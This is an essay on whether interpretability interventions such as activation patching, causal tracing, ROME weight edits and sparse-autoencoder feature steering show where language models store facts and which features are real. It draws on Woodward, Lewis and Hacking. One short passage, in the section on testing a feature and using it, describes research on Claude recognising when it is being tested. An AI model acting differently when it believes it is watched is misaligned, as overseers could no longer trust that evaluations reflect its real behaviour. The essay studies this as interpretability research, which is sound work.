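A patch can also change more than its target. Sparse autoencoders describe activations with many more features than there are dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of the first feature also raises the reading of the second by 3.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved an upper limit on the resulting error in the output. This limit falls as the features overlap less. They then trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features, penalising overlap, and retrained Gemma 2 2B around it. They tested the model by swapping the features that represent men's first names in 30 mathematical word problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty,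 compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The model's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed.

The evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. The patched answers shared 77.3% of the original wording with the strongest penalty and 76.3% without one, and weaker penalties gave lower figures than no penalty. The results also come from a model that the researchers retrained to make its features easier to separate, so they don't show how much features interfere in the original model.

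### Where Lewis and Woodward disagree

Woodward's conditions allow the patch that wakes the dormant neuron. We can describe the plane of $p$ and $q$ with two other variables, $a = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (p-q)/\sqrt{2}$, so that

$$y = \sqrt{2}\,(a - b) + r.$$

The patch changes $a$, holds $b$ fixed, and affects the output only through $a$, so it shows that $a$ is a direct cause of the output. But $b$ is also a direct cause, with the opposite effect, and the two cancel because they are equal on every natural input. Woodward can accept the patch and still deny that this part of the network contributes anything overall. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid such cases by choosing parts that, unlike $a$ and $b$, vary almost independently.

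Lewis would consider the smallest departure from the actual run in which $a$ has its new value. The patched state, (3, 2), breaks the network's rules for two neurons. Changing $p$ alone to 5 gives $a$ the same value but breaks the rules for only one neuron, which is one small miracle in Lewis's terms, and the output stays at 1. Changing $q$ alone to 4 also takes one small miracle, and the output becomes 9. Lewis's ranking doesn't clearly make either change the smaller departure, but neither gives an output of 5. By his standard, it is therefore false that the output would have been 5 if $a$ had had its new value, even though the patch produces 5.

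When features interfere, Woodward's account is stricter than Lewis's. Adding the first feature also changes the second, and if the second affects the output by a separate route, the patch fails Woodward's requirement that it act only through its target. Lewis has less reason to object, because the smallest change to the activation that raises the first reading by 10 also raises the second by 3. Preventing the rise in the second reading would take a larger change.

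Neither standard tests whether an input could produce the state. If the pair of neurons on the circle is at (1, 0), the centre is closer to it than two thirds of the natural states are, even though the centre is not a natural state. The size of a departure therefore doesn't determine whether the resulting state is natural. Woodward's conditions seem to be enough for a claim about what a component can do. A claim about what it does in normal operation also requires that the effect travel through pathways that natural inputs use.

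### Checks that would settle a case

The easiest check is to repeat the test with other replacement values. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of attention heads, by removing them and by patching them in two directions. If the results agree, a peculiarity of one value is unlikely to explain them. If they disagree, the researcher has to work out whether the values test different things or one of them distorts the network's behavior.

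A more direct check is to record which later units the patch activates and compare them with the units active on a large, varied set of natural inputs. Grant and colleagues suggest an audit of this kind. The researcher can then hold any newly active units at their natural values and repeat the patch. In the network with the dormant neuron, holding $q$ at 0 returns the output to 1, so the effect depended entirely on $q$. The natural inputs need to be varied because a backup may be inactive on the original prompt but active on others. The check can miss an unnatural combination of activations if each unit is within its normal range.

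The test would be more convincing if we found a real input that puts the component and the parts it works with into nearly the patched state. If the output changes in the same way, the patch has reproduced something the network does by itself. There may be no such input, but failing to find one does not show that the patch was misleading.

Researchers also need to know how often these checks give the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a real model and adds pathways that have no effect when it runs on the benchmark's prompts. It then scores detection methods by whether they identify the interventions that activate those pathways. Pathways that arise in training may be spread over many more units and be harder to detect.

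## Whether control over a component shows that it is real and explains the output

Researchers often draw conclusions about where a model does something and which parts it really has. Both kinds of conclusion need more evidence than a change in output after changing a component. Cutting a radio's power lead silences it, but the lead does not produce the music. Similarly, a researcher who changes a model's answer by changing one layer has not shown that the model normally produces the answer there. If turning up a "coffee" feature makes a model write about coffee, it does not follow that the feature is a real part of the model, or that it stands for coffee.

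### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find out where a language model stores a fact. They tested 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time to its original value and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

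On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

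They tested this by editing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a table that turns a key $k$, standing for a subject, into a value $v$, standing for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

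where $k_*$ is the key for the Space Needle and $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key $k$ receives only a fraction of the change, and that fraction is zero if $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k = 0$, so most other facts should survive.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but simply retraining one layer on the new answer reached 99.6%. Producing the new answer is therefore weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues took such results as support for their account of fact storage, but they relied more on the fact that ROME's edits carried over to rephrasings without changing other facts.

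### Edits that work in the wrong layer

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, causal tracing should predict which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that it knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect around a layer by restoring five neighbouring MLPs, and then edited that layer with ROME. They repeated this at nine layers and scored each edit by

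$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.99 scores about 0.99.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues also tried to predict the scores from the tracing effect, from the choice of layer, and from both.

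| Used to predict the score | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Causal tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layers 4 to 9 changed the model's output about those facts.

The ROME scores may have left little for tracing to predict, because they averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points, although there was plenty left to explain. One of the strongest relationships between tracing and editing success came from an edit designed to resemble tracing, in which they trained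 the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the model's output. These can be different layers because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose that layer 5 adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle" and layer 9 adds nothing about the Space Needle. Editing layer 9 to add 5 to the logit for "Paris" changes the answer, although layer 9 never held the fact and layer 5 still adds 3 to "Seattle". They hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

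Another reading is that the original claims about location were too strong. Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to recover the answer, not that the weights just before it supplied that information. Meng and colleagues had partly addressed this by freezing the MLPs at their noisy values, after which restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. That is good evidence that the MLPs help produce the answer. Their edits are weaker evidence about location, because they conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one layer doesn't show whether that layer held the fact before. Some of the apparent concentration may also come from the noise, since Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise gives much larger effects than swapping in a similar word.

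These readings are compatible, and tracing can still be useful under both. Tracing results averaged over many facts correctly suggested that ROME would work better on the last token of the subject's name than on other tokens. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts and two fairly small models, so tracing results and editing success might be more closely related in larger models.

ROME can treat any matrix as a table of keys and values, so it also works outside transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tests it on three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. This wide applicability is a further reason for caution, because it means that someone can use ROME to write a fact into a matrix that never stored facts.

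More recent evidence shows that a claim about location can be right for one task and wrong for another. *J-Space* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic used a method called the J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the J-lens finds a direction that tends to make the model say that token now or later. It does this by averaging, over many texts, how a small change at one layer affects the final layer:

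$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and exchanged its activation along the Spanish direction with its activation along the French one. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish. Anyone who had tried only the question about authors might have concluded that they had found the place where Claude represents the passage's language.

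### The case for real features

The best-known example of steering is from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so most features are inactive on any given token. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at once.

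One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They called the results of steering "compelling evidence" that they had interpreted such features correctly. The experiment was a fair test in one respect, because they had labelled the feature using texts that activated it and then steered the model on a prompt that did not activate it.

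A follower of Hacking could use this to argue for realism. The researchers know one effect of the feature and can produce it on demand, without a complete theory of how the model uses the feature. Physicists likewise sprayed electrons while they disagreed about what electrons were. Even if the theory that networks store concepts as directions turns out to be wrong in general, whatever makes Claude write about the bridge will still exist.

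Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a review of the evidence for such features, gives several reasons for doubt. At five or ten times its normal strength, a feature may have effects it never has in ordinary use. Researchers seldom measure what else the intervention changes. Two autoencoders trained from different random starting points also share only a minority of their features, though the strongest ones tend to recur. Physicists would have had less reason to believe in electrons if every new electron gun had emitted different particles. The review suggests that many features may be products of the autoencoder and not parts of the model. The evidence is much stronger for features that recur across autoencoders and steer the model.

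### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results in Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights. They used existing autoencoders for all 32 layers. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, which another language model had labelled.

The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it activated more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. More abstract features for regret, lists and hypothetical statements also worked as expected. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

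Other features behaved less predictably. Here a positive strength turns a feature up and a negative one turns it down.

| Label of the feature | Prompt | Strength | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee (layer 18) | "My favorite drink is" | 2 | From a margarita to coffee |
| References to coffee (layer 29) | A sentence about a funeral | −20 | From "coffin" to words such as "casket" |
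| The effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5, then 6 | From a margarita to coffee, then to hot tea |
| Mentions of tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 1, then 2 | From baseball to soccer, then to tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 2, 5 and 10 | From a hummingbird to an American robin |

The labels were also poor at telling features apart. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five groups of terms. One of the five features, with a label about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

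These failures differ in kind. The layer 29 feature responded to the letters "coff", and turning it down suppressed "coffin", so the researchers could control it, but its label was wrong. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that produces the effects, from its content, what it represents. Steering can show that a vehicle affects the output without showing what its content is. Yetman explains why causal effects alone are not enough for content. Someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, and the map would affect the floor, but not because of the streets it shows. To support a label, steering has to change the output in ways that fit that label and not the obvious alternatives.

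The appearance of soccer between baseball and tennis looks more like a failure of control, but there is little evidence for this. Ronge and colleagues show one 70-token output for each setting, all with the same random seed. If baseball and soccer were almost equally likely answers, a slight disturbance could have changed the answer without revealing anything about the feature. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources to make their examples representative, and they offer them as warnings. The examples show that a label can mislead someone who uses it to choose a feature, but not how often this happens.

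Ronge and colleagues recommend prioritizing reliable control of the output over interpretation, much as regulators approve drugs on evidence from patients without fully knowing how the drugs work. That seems right for someone who has to decide whether a steered model is safe to use. But control can also help explain the output. On Woodward's account, if researchers could predict how the output would change with each steering strength, over a stated range of prompts, they would have explained something about it. On Lewis's account, it would be enough to learn that the feature was among the causes. Neither account requires them to understand what happens inside the feature. They would still need to show that it was active in the model's ordinary answers, because a feature that acts only when somebody turns it up explains only the steered answers.

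### Testing a feature and using it

Hacking believed in electrons because physicists used them to investigate other things, not just because they could manipulate them. Most steering experiments do not meet this standard. Templeton and colleagues, for example, turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature to check their interpretation of it, not to study something else.

The swap from Spanish to French comes much closer. The researchers used the two directions to find out whether Claude relies on the same representation for writing in a language and for answering questions about it, so they learned about Claude as well as about the directions. *J-Space* describes another case, in which Claude had to continue a poem after the line "The soldier marched into the night". The J-lens showed that Claude was planning to use "fight" as the rhyme. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the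 ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence that Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it.

Hacking wanted devices that regularly succeed, and these tools are less dependable than electrons. When the researchers replaced France with China in prompts that asked for a capital, a language or a continent, Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". But in a systematic test of such swaps, the answer changed appropriately in only 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. The choice of directions is also somewhat circular. The J-lens selects them for their effect on what a model will say, so their effect on its answers to questions is not surprising. It is more informative that Claude went on writing in Spanish, because nothing in the method guaranteed that.

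Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies interpretability, points to another possible case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic had studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. Researchers could turn down a direction that represents being tested, and so use it as a tool for studying how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. Their conclusion would be unreliable if turning the direction down also made the model less cautious in general, so they would need to check for this.

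Even regular success would not settle what kind of thing a feature is. Engineers routinely use the holes in semiconductors, yet Gelfert denies that holes are things. A feature might likewise be a pattern in what many neurons do together. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call the grammatical structures that linguists describe "Real Patterns", which have proved fruitful for understanding both brains and language models. They cite causal interventions as evidence that the models represent such structures. This claim is weaker than saying that features are separate objects, but it is enough for most explanations of a model's behaviour.

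### Is there one right set of features?

Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had a single feature for San Francisco. The next largest had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. Many researchers treat such splitting as a defect because they assume there is a true set of features to find. Williams and colleagues reject this assumption and favour explanatory pluralism. On this view, a way of dividing a network into features may be good for controlling outputs but poor for detecting deception, and researchers should judge each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

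But in *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who argues that a network's own mechanisms are its "legible building blocks". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. If that is right, researchers could often study parts that training produced instead of features that an autoencoder constructs, and would have less need to choose between rival sets of features. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some enthusiasts have exaggerated it.

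Even if most neurons have one function, pluralism about levels can still be true, because organs are real even though they are made of cells. A better objection to pluralism is that people can use it to excuse bad measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. Some of those maps may be compatible. One San Francisco feature and eleven narrower ones can both be correct, just as a map of a country and maps of its counties can. But if two sets of features predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong, whatever its purpose. Pluralists can accept this, since they also want features that support correct predictions.

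The largest research teams no longer treat a complete decomposition as their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

### Experiments that could settle each question

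Researchers could use ROME to check whether causal tracing can find where a fact is stored. They could write the same new fact into layer 3 of one copy of a model and layer 15 of another, so that they knew which weights produced the new answer in each. Tracing would have found the right weights if it pointed to layer 3 in the first copy and layer 15 in the second. If it pointed to the same middle layers in both, it would be measuring something else, perhaps which layers facts about any subject pass through. Even if tracing passed this test, it might still do badly on facts that ordinary training has spread over many layers.

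Evidence about where a model stores a fact it learned in training has to come from unedited weights. If the suspected layers store the fact, removing their contribution should make the model lose it but keep other facts about the same subject. Researchers also have to check for backup components that could supply the fact when that contribution is removed. After an edit, they should measure what the suspected layers still add. If those layers still raise the logit for the original answer, "Seattle", the edit has outweighed the stored fact without replacing it.

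There is good reason to think a feature is part of the model if autoencoders trained from different starting points all find it, and if changing it by amounts that occur naturally alters the output. To test the feature's label, researchers should write down in advance which results would count against it. For a feature labelled "coffee", these would include any effect on the model's output about coffins.

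Hacking's kind of evidence requires an experiment that uses the component to study something else and gives a result that can be checked independently. The swap from Spanish to French is a good candidate, and researchers could repeat it with features from a sparse autoencoder, which does not select directions for their effect on what the model will say. If Claude again named a French author and kept writing in Spanish, two differently built tools would have given the same result, as two microscopes did when both showed the dense bodies in platelets. If Claude switched to writing in French, the original result might depend more on which directions the J-lens can find than on how Claude handles language.
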